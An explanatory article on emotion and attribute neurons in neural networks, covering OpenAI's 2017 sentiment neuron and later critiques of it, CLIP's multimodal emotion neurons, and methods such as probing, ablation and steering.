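# Emotion and attribute neurons in language models and vision models: does the phenomenon generalise?

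## What are emotion and attribute neurons, and what would it mean for them to generalise?

An emotion neuron is a single unit of an artificial neural network whose value rises or falls with an emotion in the network's input, such as the anger in a message or the joy on a photographed face. An attribute neuron does the same for a characteristic of a person, such as gender, age or home region. Interest in these units owes much to two findings at the AI company OpenAI. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) described a language model trained only to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units carried almost all the information about whether a review was favourable. In 2021, OpenAI researchers reported similar work on CLIP, a pair of networks that learn to match pictures with their captions. They found units that each respond to one concept, sometimes an emotion,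 across photographs, drawings and written words.

The review model processes text and CLIP's image network processes pictures, so the resemblance suggests that quite different networks may develop the same sort of unit. Whether they do depends partly on what counts as an emotion neuron and partly on what it means for units in two networks to be the same.

### Neurons and directions

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. To compute it, the network multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give an example with inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008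 + 0.606 = 0.666. Their function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is 0.666. In image networks that slide small filters across a picture, "neuron" usually means a whole filter, which produces a grid of values, one for each place in the image.

Nothing obliges a network to reserve one neuron for one concept. A concept may instead lie along a direction (or vector), a weighted combination of many neurons that researchers treat as one quantity. Take an invented layer of three neurons and its activations for four texts:

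| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 1 + neuron 2 − neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy A | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Happy B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Sad A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Sad B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The weighted sum in the last column perfectly separates the happy texts from the sad ones, but no single neuron does. Neuron 1 is 2 for both Happy B and Sad A, and neuron 3 is 3 for both. Neuron 2 is 1 for every text except Happy B.

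Researchers can calculate the weights from a model's activations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over stories about that emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed from each vector the patterns that dominate emotionally neutral text. In the invented layer, the happy texts average (3, 2.5, 2.5) and all four texts average (2.75, 1.75, 3), so the happiness vector is (0.25, 0.75, −0.5). Multiplying each text's activations by these weights and adding the results gives 0.75 and 2 for the happy texts and −0.25 and −0.5 for the sad ones.

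Today's language models are transformers, in which each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. A search for single emotion neurons has better prospects inside certain blocks of a transformer than in the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that inside these blocks a function like ReLU acts on each number separately, which makes single neurons natural candidates for carrying a meaning. The residual stream has no such step, so a concept there may lie along any direction.

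### What "emotion" refers to

"Emotion" can refer to the sentiment of a text (whether it is favourable or unfavourable), the emotion that a text or picture depicts (in a character or on a face), or the emotion that a model's own output may express. These can differ, as when an enthusiastic review of a tragic film has positive sentiment but may describe little except grief.

To separate depicted from expressed emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user's mood differs from the mood of a suitable reply, such as a message from someone fired after fifteen years in a job. The readings of the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message barely correlated with the readings just before the reply began (r = 0.11). The later readings predicted the tone of the reply better (r = 0.87) than the earlier ones did (r = 0.59). The same vector can therefore track the user's emotion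 at one point in a conversation and the reply's at another, so a description of an "anger direction" is incomplete without specifying whose anger it tracks.

None of these properties implies that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion, and they stress that these patterns do not imply subjective experience.

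Many psychological accounts arrange emotions along two main axes: valence, which is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal, which is how intense it is. Outrage and melancholy are both unpleasant but differ greatly in arousal, as do enthusiasm and quiet fulfilment, which are both pleasant. Sentiment corresponds roughly to valence alone, so a unit that responds only to sentiment does not distinguish fury from grief and is not equivalent to a set of neurons for separate emotions. The two axes also appear in language models. Among the 171 emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main axis of variation correlated with human ratings of valence at r = 0.81, and the next with ratings of arousal at r = 0.66, over the 45 emotions that had human ratings. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, and expect that much simpler models of word meaning might yield a similar layout.

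### Evidence that a neuron stands for an emotion

Researchers usually start by finding the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, either by running a large collection through the network or by constructing an image that maximises the activation. This quickly produces a hypothesis, but it can mislead because the top few inputs are a small fraction of everything the neuron responds to, and they depend on the collection. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model, seemed to pick out song titles, but its strongest examples among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset had nothing to do with them. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets in the BERT study. Similarly, a neuron whose top images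 are weeping faces might respond to sadness, or merely to close-ups. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things.

Classification accuracy is a more systematic test. A probe is a classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's activations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). It is usually linear, so it learns a direction. To test single neurons, researchers can restrict a probe to one neuron at a time, or penalise it for every weight it uses. OpenAI found the sentiment neuron with a penalty of that kind. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was distributed as random noise and so could not have helped the model with its task.

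A probe can also learn quirks of its training examples. Sofroniew and colleagues trained one to detect the emotion a character has, whether or not the character shows it. Its accuracy ranged from 39 to 83 per cent across five types of dialogue, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most strongly contained little discernible emotion, a problem its accuracy on the dialogues had not revealed. The researchers declined to treat the probe as a real measure of hidden emotion.

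In ablation, researchers set a neuron or direction to zero, or to its average, and run the model again to see what it loses. Feucht and Bau describe a scene classifier in which zeroing one unit that responded to snow cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent. For emotions, *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports that zeroing the two to four top-ranked neurons in each layer sharply lowered an emotion score, and that zeroing more, up to 128, had little further effect. That score measures how far the residual stream lies along an emotion direction, so the experiment is more direct evidence about the model's internal state than about what it writes.

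A large ablation effect may come partly from how much the ablation disturbs the model's activations. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) took eight emotion directions from two small Qwen language models. Probes using only these directions distinguished positive from negative tweets with 88.66 and 90.70 per cent accuracy. Removing the directions reduced the models' accuracy on the same kind of task by 9.33 and 9.67 percentage points, while removing random directions reduced it by less than one. But removing the emotion directions also changed the activations far more. When the researchers scaled that change down to match the size of the random removal, accuracy fell by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than with the random removal. On sentences from film reviews, the difference was not statistically significant after correction. The scaled-down removal leaves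 part of the emotion signal in place, so it measures the effect per unit of change but not how much the model depends on the whole signal.

The opposite error is to conclude that a neuron does nothing because one intervention on it has little effect. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested a multilingual version of BERT on the grammatical gender of Spanish words. Zeroing 50 relevant neurons caused errors in only 1 per cent of predictions. Shifting the same neurons towards the values typical of the other gender caused errors in 49 per cent, and in 37 per cent of all predictions the model gave the right word in the wrong gender.

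That shift is a form of steering, in which researchers raise a neuron's activation or add a direction while the model runs and observe the output. In the invented layer, adding twice the happiness vector to Sad A turns (2, 1, 3) into (2.5, 2.5, 2), whose weighted sum is 3, the same as for a happy text. OpenAI steered its review model by overwriting the sentiment neuron's value, which changed the sentiment of the text the model generated. Steering shows that later layers respond to the quantity, but not that they rely on it when the model runs normally, and Khan and colleagues note this limit in their own results. They also compared their vectors with 50 random directions of equal strength. A raw valence direction moved the model's judgements less than the most effective random direction, but after they removed from it the patterns common in neutral text, it moved them more than any of the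 50.

Research groups differ in how much of this they require. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) describes emotion neurons as neurons that respond selectively to specific emotions, which concerns only their activations. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard for what they call a feature. Its activation must predict the concept, and changing it must change the behaviour associated with the concept. Two networks can look alike simply because nobody has intervened on either, so the stricter standard is better for comparing them.

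### Four senses of generalising

Suppose that a neuron in one network has passed all these tests. The claim that the phenomenon generalises can still mean four things.

| Sense | Claim | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | The same kind of neuron arises in text models and in vision models | Single neurons for an emotion pass the tests in separately trained networks of both kinds | An equally thorough search of one kind finds only combinations of neurons, or nothing |
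| Shared units | Within one model, the same neuron responds to an emotion whether read, seen or heard | Ablating one neuron impairs recognition of angry words, faces and voices alike | Each kind of input has its own neurons, and ablating one set spares the others |
| Shared geometry | The emotions stand in the same relations to one another, whichever neurons or directions carry them | Emotions that lie close together in one modality or model do so in the other, more than with shuffled labels | Fear lies next to surprise in one and next to anger in the other |
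| Causal transfer | A direction from one modality or model changes behaviour as expected in another | A fear direction from stories makes a model read a neutral face as afraid, and a random direction does not | The direction has no effect, or no more specific an effect than a random one |

The same senses of "generalise" apply to attributes, although attributes have no obvious counterpart to valence and arousal. For age, for example, shared geometry would mean that the age groups fall in the same order.

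A layer of four neurons can show that these claims are independent. Let the text vectors for joy, anger and sadness be (2, 0, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0), and let the picture vectors hold the same numbers in the last two places: (0, 0, 2, 0), (0, 0, −1, 1) and (0, 0, −1, −1). The distances between emotions are identical for text and pictures, so the two have the same geometry even though they share no neurons. Whether the text vector for joy would alter the model's reading of a picture depends on whether later layers use both pairs of neurons to produce the answer, which can't be determined from these vectors. A type of neuron can also recur across networks without being shared between text and pictures within one network. A text network and a vision network might each develop a sadness neuron, while a network that handles both kinds of input has a separate sadness neuron for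 each.

In real models, emotion vectors can nearly fail one test of generalisation and pass another. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared emotion vectors from stories with emotion vectors from images in three vision-language models, which are language models that also receive images. For the same emotion, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was only 0.15 to 0.31, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The vectors from stories still steered the models' interpretation of faces about as well as the vectors from images did.

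A shared valence axis is weak evidence of a deep common structure if simple models of word meaning have one too, so the finer relations among emotions are better evidence. To test causal transfer between two separately trained models, researchers must first fit a map from one model's activations to the other's, because the twelfth neuron of one has no particular connection with the twelfth neuron of the other. If they fit the map on examples of emotions, the fitting itself may create the correspondence they hope to find. Xing and colleagues therefore also fitted theirs on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, without using the emotion vectors or their labels.

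## What did the sentiment neuron found in 2017 do, and did the finding hold up?

The sentiment neuron was a by-product of research on how a network can learn to summarise text without labelled examples. Earlier attempts had classified reviews poorly. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) suspected that the training text was part of the reason, since one of the best-known models had learned from books, so they trained on reviews instead. They trained the network to predict the next byte, which in English text is nearly always the next character, and were unsure whether such a low-level task would produce any high-level concepts.

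### The model

The training data were 82 million Amazon product reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion bytes in all. The network was a multiplicative LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) works through a text in order and carries a list of numbers, called the cell state, from each byte to the next. At every byte it updates each unit by the same rule:

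new value = forget gate × old value + input gate × candidate

The forget and input gates lie between 0 and 1, and the candidate lies between −1 and 1. The network computes all three from the current byte and the outputs of all 4,096 units at the previous byte. Suppose a unit's value is 0.8 in a favourable review, and the reviewer then mentions a broken zip. With a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of −1, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.22. In the multiplicative version, the weights connecting one step to the next also depend on the current byte. Radford and colleagues chose this version because it learned faster than an ordinary LSTM in their trials.

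Training made one pass through the data and took a month on four graphics processors. The finished model scored 1.12 bits per byte, which means it gave the correct next byte a probability of about 46 per cent (geometric mean).

### How a penalty exposed one unit

To classify a text, Radford and colleagues ran it through the model, took the 4,096 final cell values and squeezed each into the range from −1 to 1. They then trained a logistic regression on these values, leaving the language model itself unchanged. A logistic regression multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the text is positive. Training chose the weights that minimised

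prediction error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. The usual alternative, L2, adds up the squares of the weights. Radford and colleagues preferred L1 because it worked better when they had very few labelled examples.

An invented case shows why the choice matters. Let one strong unit be 1 higher on average for positive reviews than for negative ones, and let each of 100 weak units be 0.1 higher. Each set of weights below separates the average scores of positive and negative reviews by exactly 1:

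| Weight on the strong unit | Weight on each weak unit | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The L1 penalty is lowest when the classifier puts all its weight on the strong unit, whereas the L2 penalty is lowest when it spreads the weight across the strong and weak units. The L1 penalty led OpenAI's researchers to the sentiment neuron. They noticed that their L1 classifier used surprisingly few units, investigated, and found that one of them predicted sentiment very well.

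In the invented case, the 100 weak units together could separate the reviews without any other unit, yet an L1 classifier gives them no weight. So a classifier that relies on one unit is good evidence that the unit is an efficient source of information about sentiment, but not that it is the only source.

### What the unit could do

On IMDB film reviews, the unit's final values formed two clearly separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this value alone classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, which beat a strong supervised method (91.87 per cent) but not the best result at the time (94.09 per cent). Using all 4,096 units raised accuracy only to 92.88 per cent, which is about 7.5 per cent fewer errors. Radford and colleagues inferred that this one unit held almost all the information the model retained about sentiment.

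The unit tracked sentiment through a review. Words such as "best" and "horrendous" moved it sharply, but it also shifted at the ends of phrases and sentences, which a simple tally of good and bad words would not do. In a sentence complaining that nearly all of something "got lost in the film", OpenAI's researchers saw a negative shift after "lost" and a larger one at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" carries no sentiment.

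A classifier using the full set of units did best on short texts resembling the training data. On the binary version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews marked as positive or negative, it reached 91.8 per cent accuracy, against 90.2 per cent for the previous best, an ensemble of 30 models. With only 11 labelled sentences it matched an earlier supervised network trained on 6,920, and with 232 it matched the ensemble. That makes sense if one unit holds most of the information about sentiment, because the classifier then has little to learn beyond which unit to use and where to put the threshold.

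The advantage disappeared on other kinds of task. The model scored 94.6 per cent at judging whether a sentence was subjective or objective, against 95.5 for the best supervised method. On opinion polarity it scored 88.5 per cent, against 93.3 for the same supervised method and 89.3 for a model trained on books. The polarity result is more informative because polarity is very close to sentiment. The model also did badly at rating how closely two descriptions of images or videos were related, with a correlation of 0.792 against 0.858 for the model trained on books. Radford and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a network trained on product reviews to capture the content of a caption, the kind of text CLIP later learned from.

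On 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. Using 10,000 times as many labels raised it by just over one percentage point, to 95.22 per cent. A linear classifier that counted common words and phrases did slightly better, at 95.64 per cent. Radford and colleagues suggested that the model had learned little about hospitality or atmosphere from product reviews, and that in long texts it relied mainly on the last few sentences.

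### Setting the unit by hand

Radford and colleagues tested whether the unit influenced what the model wrote by generating reviews with the unit fixed at 1 or −1. The reviews mostly matched the setting. With the unit at 1, the model produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money. All the samples generated at −1 contained some negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones, including one that began "great product but no seller".

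The researchers suspected that this reflected the training data, which contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. If so, the positive samples are weak evidence, because the model would probably have written mostly favourable reviews anyway. The negative samples are stronger evidence because they go against this tendency. But Radford and colleagues gave only a handful of samples, and they didn't measure how often fixing the unit's value worked or compare it with fixing another unit. Holding the unit at an extreme for a whole review is also quite unlike normal operation, in which its value rises and falls from phrase to phrase.

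Other researchers used the method in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) to control the sentiment of fake reviews, again by setting the unit to +1 or −1. They used a looser criterion for identifying the unit than in the original work, accepting any unit whose values fell into two groups across several sentiment datasets.

### The claim that the phenomenon is general

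When OpenAI's researchers announced the result, they said they believed the phenomenon was "a general property of certain large neural networks" trained to predict the next part of their input. They suggested that a network trained to predict the next frame of a video might learn to represent objects, scenes and actions.

The paper itself leaves open why the model represented sentiment so neatly, but offers two possible explanations. One is that sentiment helps to predict the text of a review. If a reviewer has complained for three sentences, "I would" is more likely to continue with "not recommend" than with "buy again", so a network that tracks the reviewer's opinion will make better predictions. The other is that the LSTM's update rule gates each unit separately, which may make the network more likely to keep a concept in one unit than to spread it over many.

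If sentiment has its own unit because it is so useful for predicting reviews, a network trained on encyclopaedias or legal documents might have no such unit. If the gates are responsible, networks without them might represent sentiment equally well, but along a direction that spans many units. Both explanations could be true, in which case the sentiment neuron would depend on both the training text and the type of network.

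Earlier researchers had already found interpretable units in LSTMs, including some that tracked the position within a line or whether the text was inside quotation marks. Radford and colleagues saw the sentiment neuron as a larger-scale case of the same thing. *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* (2018) describes about 40 such units in another character-level model. One responded to closing punctuation, and another to contexts likely to precede endings such as "-ation". A third responded to complete words, including the "it" in "its", although its activation had almost no correlation (0.08) with the probability that the model gave to a following space. These concepts are much simpler than sentiment and concern the form of the text more than its meaning.

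### How much sentiment lies elsewhere in the network

The most direct challenge to the original interpretation came two years later. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, took the weights that OpenAI had released and trained new classifiers on four datasets: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, Amazon customer reviews, and the full-length IMDB reviews. For each they compared a classifier that used all the units, one that used every unit except the sentiment neuron, and one that used the sentiment neuron alone. The last column of this table follows from their figures:

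| Dataset | All units | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron only | Share of the neuron's errors that the other units remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% | 28% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% | 19% |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% | 26% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% | 10% |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, so a new linear classifier could get nearly all of the neuron's information about sentiment from the rest of the network. The claim that one unit held almost all of this information was based on IMDB, the most favourable of the four datasets in the table. On the other three, adding the remaining units eliminated between a fifth and more than a quarter of the errors made with the neuron alone.

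Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. Most of these classifiers beat the one that used only the sentiment neuron. A random set of 100 has a 2.4 per cent chance of including any particular one of the 4,096 units, so the presence of the sentiment neuron in some sets can't explain the result. When they removed units cumulatively, from the highest classifier weight to the lowest, accuracy on the Treebank fell to that of the sentiment neuron alone only when about 100 units were left. They also trained a classifier on each unit separately and found some others that rivalled the sentiment neuron.

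This evidence refutes the idea that sentiment was stored in one place, but the neuron was still unusual. Sentiment information was so concentrated in it that matching it took roughly 100 typical units, even though a classifier trained on 100 units has 100 weights to adjust rather than one. The single units that rival it are stronger evidence against its uniqueness, because they are compared with it one to one.

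Donnelly and Roegiest's stronger claim, that the neuron sometimes makes a classifier worse, has little support. It depends on a difference of 0.11 percentage points on one dataset, and they give no margin of error for it. They also removed each of the 4,096 units in turn, and the most beneficial removal raised accuracy on the Treebank from 91.76 to 92.15 per cent. But with that many removals, a few small gains are likely by chance, and removing several of the apparently harmful units together brought no substantial improvement.

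Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier, not from the language model. The neuron was still active while the model processed each review, and at every byte its output fed into the updates of all the other units. Some of the sentiment in those units may therefore have come from the neuron. To find out, researchers would have to hold the neuron at zero while the model processes the reviews, then test both the remaining units and the model's predictions.

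Sukumaran (2025) ablated single units in eight LSTM language models, but studied grammatical gender, such as whether an adjective agrees with its noun, rather than sentiment. Each model had between one and five units whose removal significantly disrupted agreement, by more than 40 per cent in some sentences containing nouns of a conflicting gender. An LSTM can therefore depend heavily on very few units for some properties of language. The classifier results do not show whether OpenAI's model depended on its sentiment neuron in the same way.

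### What the unit measures

Donnelly and Roegiest also questioned using only the final cell values, which might give the end of a text too much influence. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the Treebank, the classifier's accuracy fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, close to chance. Adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.16 per cent. One extra word hardly affected accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten copies of a positive word reduced it to 50.30 per cent.

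When the researchers instead averaged each unit's values over the whole text, the same additions had little effect. Accuracy stayed at about 89 per cent on the Treebank with either word, and was 89.73 per cent on IMDB even after ten positive words were added. However, averaging lowered accuracy on unaltered text in the three datasets of short texts, to 88.03 per cent on the Treebank, for example.

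The attack affected a classifier that used all the units, so the weakness is not unique to the sentiment neuron. Still, it fits what Radford and colleagues observed when they followed the neuron through a review, and it suggests that the final value reflects the current tone of the text more than its overall sentiment. Averaging also made the neuron appear less dominant, because more units then received large weights. How concentrated sentiment appears to be in one unit therefore depends partly on when researchers take the reading and on the penalty they use.

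### Whether a dominant unit reappears

A unit found in one trained network might be an accident of its random starting weights. Donnelly and Roegiest therefore reproduced the whole model, and again found one unit whose weight stood out. Its sign was reversed, so high values now meant negative sentiment, and they note the same reversal in a reproduction by NVIDIA. The reversal doesn't show that the units differ, because flipping the sign of a unit's candidate values and of every weight applied to its output leaves the network's predictions exactly the same. Either sign can therefore emerge from a random start.

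NVIDIA's published figures are mostly for the accuracy of whole models. Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, retrained the 4,096-unit network on the same Amazon reviews, using up to 128 processors and much larger batches of text. In their main comparison, five versions trained with different batch sizes scored between 90.1 and 91.2 per cent on the Treebank and between 90.4 and 92.7 per cent on IMDB. A network with 8,192 units reached 93.8 per cent on the Treebank. Their code, *sentiment discovery*, fits one classifier on all the units and then, by default, another on the most relevant unit alone, but the paper gives no accuracy for that unit. The results confirm that such models learn sentiment well, but do not show how much of what each model learns about sentiment is concentrated in a single unit.

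Puri and colleagues' tests of different learning rates give some support to the idea that sentiment helps with prediction. Models that predicted reviews badly also carried less usable information about sentiment. A model that needed 1.110 bits per character scored 89.0 per cent on the Treebank, while one that needed 1.380 bits scored 75.2 per cent and one that needed 1.476 bits scored 65.4 per cent. This evidence is only suggestive, because poor training might have damaged both abilities independently, and it does not show how many units were involved.

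OpenAI researchers later trained much wider LSTMs, with almost twenty thousand units and most of the possible connections missing. OpenAI's *Block Sparse GPU Kernels* reports that these reduced the error on IMDB to 5.01 per cent, from 7.12 per cent for the original model and a previous record of 5.91 per cent. The gain over the original model was far larger than the gain from using all of that model's units instead of the sentiment neuron alone. But these error rates are for whole networks, so the improvement could come from one stronger unit or from many useful ones.

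Results are mixed for concepts other than sentiment, even in LSTMs. *Concept neurons*, a project on parts of speech, trained a byte-level LSTM on a large collection of text and applied a logistic regression to its cell values, much as Radford and colleagues had done. Only some parts of speech could be read from a single neuron. So the LSTM's gates do not guarantee one neuron per concept, although they may make it more likely.

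A network without those gates would be a better test of OpenAI's general claim. Kant, Puri and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Text Classification With Large Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained both a multiplicative LSTM and a transformer on the Amazon reviews. After further training on labelled sentences, the transformer scored 90.9 per cent on the Treebank and the LSTM 90.4 per cent, so the LSTM design is not necessary for learning sentiment. But the further training altered both networks, so we can't tell from the scores whether the transformer had represented sentiment in one unit or along a direction across several before that training.

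Kant and colleagues also tested how well the models detected eight emotions in tweets, a task for which a sentiment unit alone would not be enough. The transformer generally did better than the LSTM, and further training on labelled examples improved both significantly. The transformer's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 at best, reached 0.78 for anger and 0.73 for fear, but only 0.37 for surprise.

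## What are the emotion neurons in CLIP, and how do they compare with the sentiment neuron?

CLIP's emotion neurons are in a network that processes only pictures, though captions influenced its training, while the sentiment neuron arose in a network that processed only text. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures from the internet and their captions. One of its two networks turns a picture into a vector, and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The cosine similarity between the two vectors measures how well the picture and caption match.

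During training, CLIP compares each picture with its own caption and with the captions of other pictures. Suppose a batch contains three pictures, and one of them has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and of 0.2 and 0.1 with the other two. CLIP multiplies these by a learned scale, here 10, and a softmax function turns the resulting 3, 2 and 1 into probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Training then adjusts both networks to raise the probability of the correct caption, here 67 per cent. The finished model can classify pictures without further training. A researcher writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the picture.

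Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported the emotion neurons in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They examined the last convolutional layer of the image network in several CLIP models, concentrating on a mid-sized model with about 2,560 neurons in that layer. Captions never pass through this network, so a neuron that "responds to text" is responding to pictures of text, such as a photographed sign or a word printed on a white background. Training requires the image network to agree with the text network, but nothing in the training objective requires a smiling face and a picture of the word "joy" to activate the same neuron.

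### How the researchers identified the neurons

Goh and colleagues began with three kinds of evidence for each neuron: the pictures in a large collection that activated it most, the English words that activated it most when rendered as pictures, and artificial images optimised to activate it. The artificial images are less reliable when a neuron responds to several sorts of picture, because the optimisation may mix a face, a word and a logo into nonsense, or show only one of them.

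To get round this, they steered the optimisation towards one theme at a time. For faces, they trained a linear probe on the network's lower layers to distinguish faces from ordinary pictures, and then maximised

neuron's activation + Σ (probe weight × lower-layer activation × gradient)

The gradient is how much the neuron's activation would change if that lower-layer activation rose slightly. The second term therefore rewards lower-layer activity that both indicates a face and helps to activate the neuron. A simpler term without the gradient would reward any face, and it produced much worse images. A face in the resulting image is weak evidence about what the neuron responds to, because the method rewards faces. The face's expression is better evidence, because the probe learned only to tell faces from other pictures.

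All three methods focus on what activates a neuron most, and that kind of evidence misled people about the BERT neuron for "song titles". For a few neurons, the researchers therefore divided the range of activations into equal bands, sampled the same number of pictures from each, and had someone sort the pictures into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. They used about 650 pictures for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. More than 90 per cent of the pictures with an activation above 30 standard deviations were related to him, while those with weaker activations included pictures of close associates such as Mike Pence.

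This procedure estimates what share of the pictures at a given activation belong to a category, but not what share of the category's pictures activate the neuron. Most pictures produce activations near zero, so a sadness neuron could miss many sad faces without this showing in the plot. Of the neurons in the emotion family, only the one for mental illness was tested this way. The evidence for the others is mainly the pictures and words that activate them most strongly, and the images optimised to activate them.

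### What the neurons respond to

Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the layer and judged 76 per cent interpretable (with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 64 to 88 per cent), 18 per cent polysemantic and 6 per cent uninterpretable. They found dozens of neurons for emotions, and others for subjects including people, regions, brands and art styles.

The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words such as "joy". The surprise neuron responds to shocked faces, even when something covers most of the face, and to written slang such as "OMG!" and "WTF". Others respond to crying, sleepiness or evil. Emotion neurons can also respond to body language, drawings and animals' expressions. A few are narrower, including one for silly expressions that responds most to pouting "duckface" selfies and peace signs.

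The researchers used "emotion" loosely. They included a neuron for creativity, which responds to art studios, partly because some psychologists' charts of feelings list creativity. For some neurons, emotion is only a secondary function. A neuron that mostly responds to jails contributes to "persecuted", and one that mostly responds to question marks contributes to "curious".

The "mental illness" neuron responds most strongly to pictures containing words for negative states ("depression", "lonely"), treatment ("therapy") or insults ("psycho"). Sad or stressed faces and pictures of drugs activate it more weakly. Pictures of sport, exercise and music events give the most negative values, and many pictures of pets and travel also give negative values. The neuron responds to a broad range of unpleasant states rather than one emotion. The blind labelling shows that its response to ordinary sadness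 lies mainly in the low and middle parts of its range, so looking only at its top pictures would miss this.

Goh and colleagues compared such neurons with cells in the human brain. In 2005, neuroscientists described a cell that responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Feucht and Bau object to the analogy in their course notes. The brain findings are contentious, and Gabriel Kreiman, one of the scientists behind them, now doubts that line of work. Feucht and Bau also point out that matching pictures to captions already forces CLIP to represent high-level meaning, so the surprising part is that some of this meaning is concentrated in single neurons. Goh and colleagues prefer to think of the neurons as something like topics, responding to things that tend to occur together. This description fits the evidence better than a detector of emotional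 states does, because a picture of the word "joy" need not show anyone joyful, and a smile is an unreliable sign of what a person feels.

### How a caption about jealousy draws on image neurons

CLIP can match pictures with captions about jealousy or boredom, even though it has far fewer emotion neurons than English has words for emotions. To see how, Goh and colleagues simplified the last steps of the model so that they could read off each neuron's contribution to a match.

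The last convolutional layer produces a grid of values for every neuron, one for each place in the picture. CLIP takes a weighted average over the places, with weights that depend on the picture, and multiplies the result by fixed matrices to get the picture's vector. If the grid were the same everywhere, the weighting would make no difference. The picture's vector would then be a fixed matrix P times the list of neuron activations x, apart from a constant. With t for the caption's vector, and ignoring the division by the vectors' lengths, the match score is

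(Px) · t = x · (Pᵀt) = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

This score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the picture's activations for a fixed caption and linear in the caption's vector for a fixed picture. The weights w depend only on the caption, so each caption acts as a ready-made linear classifier over image neurons. Suppose that "I feel jealous" gives weights of 0.6 to a success neuron, 0.5 to a grumpy neuron and −0.2 to a soft-smile neuron. A picture with activations of 2, 3 and 0 scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.7, while one with activations of 2, 0 and 3 scores 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Both pictures activate the success neuron equally, but the first matches the caption far better because it activates the grumpy neuron instead of the soft-smile neuron.

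For the real model, the researchers took emotion words from a psychologist's "feeling wheel" and put each into three prompts: "i am feeling" followed by the word, and two others describing the expression on the writer's face. They calculated the weights for each prompt and trained a sparse logistic regression to identify the word from the weights. The neurons this classifier relied on form a short code for each word:

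| Emotion word | Image neurons in its code |
|---|---|
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |
| Inquisitive | question mark + shocked |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |

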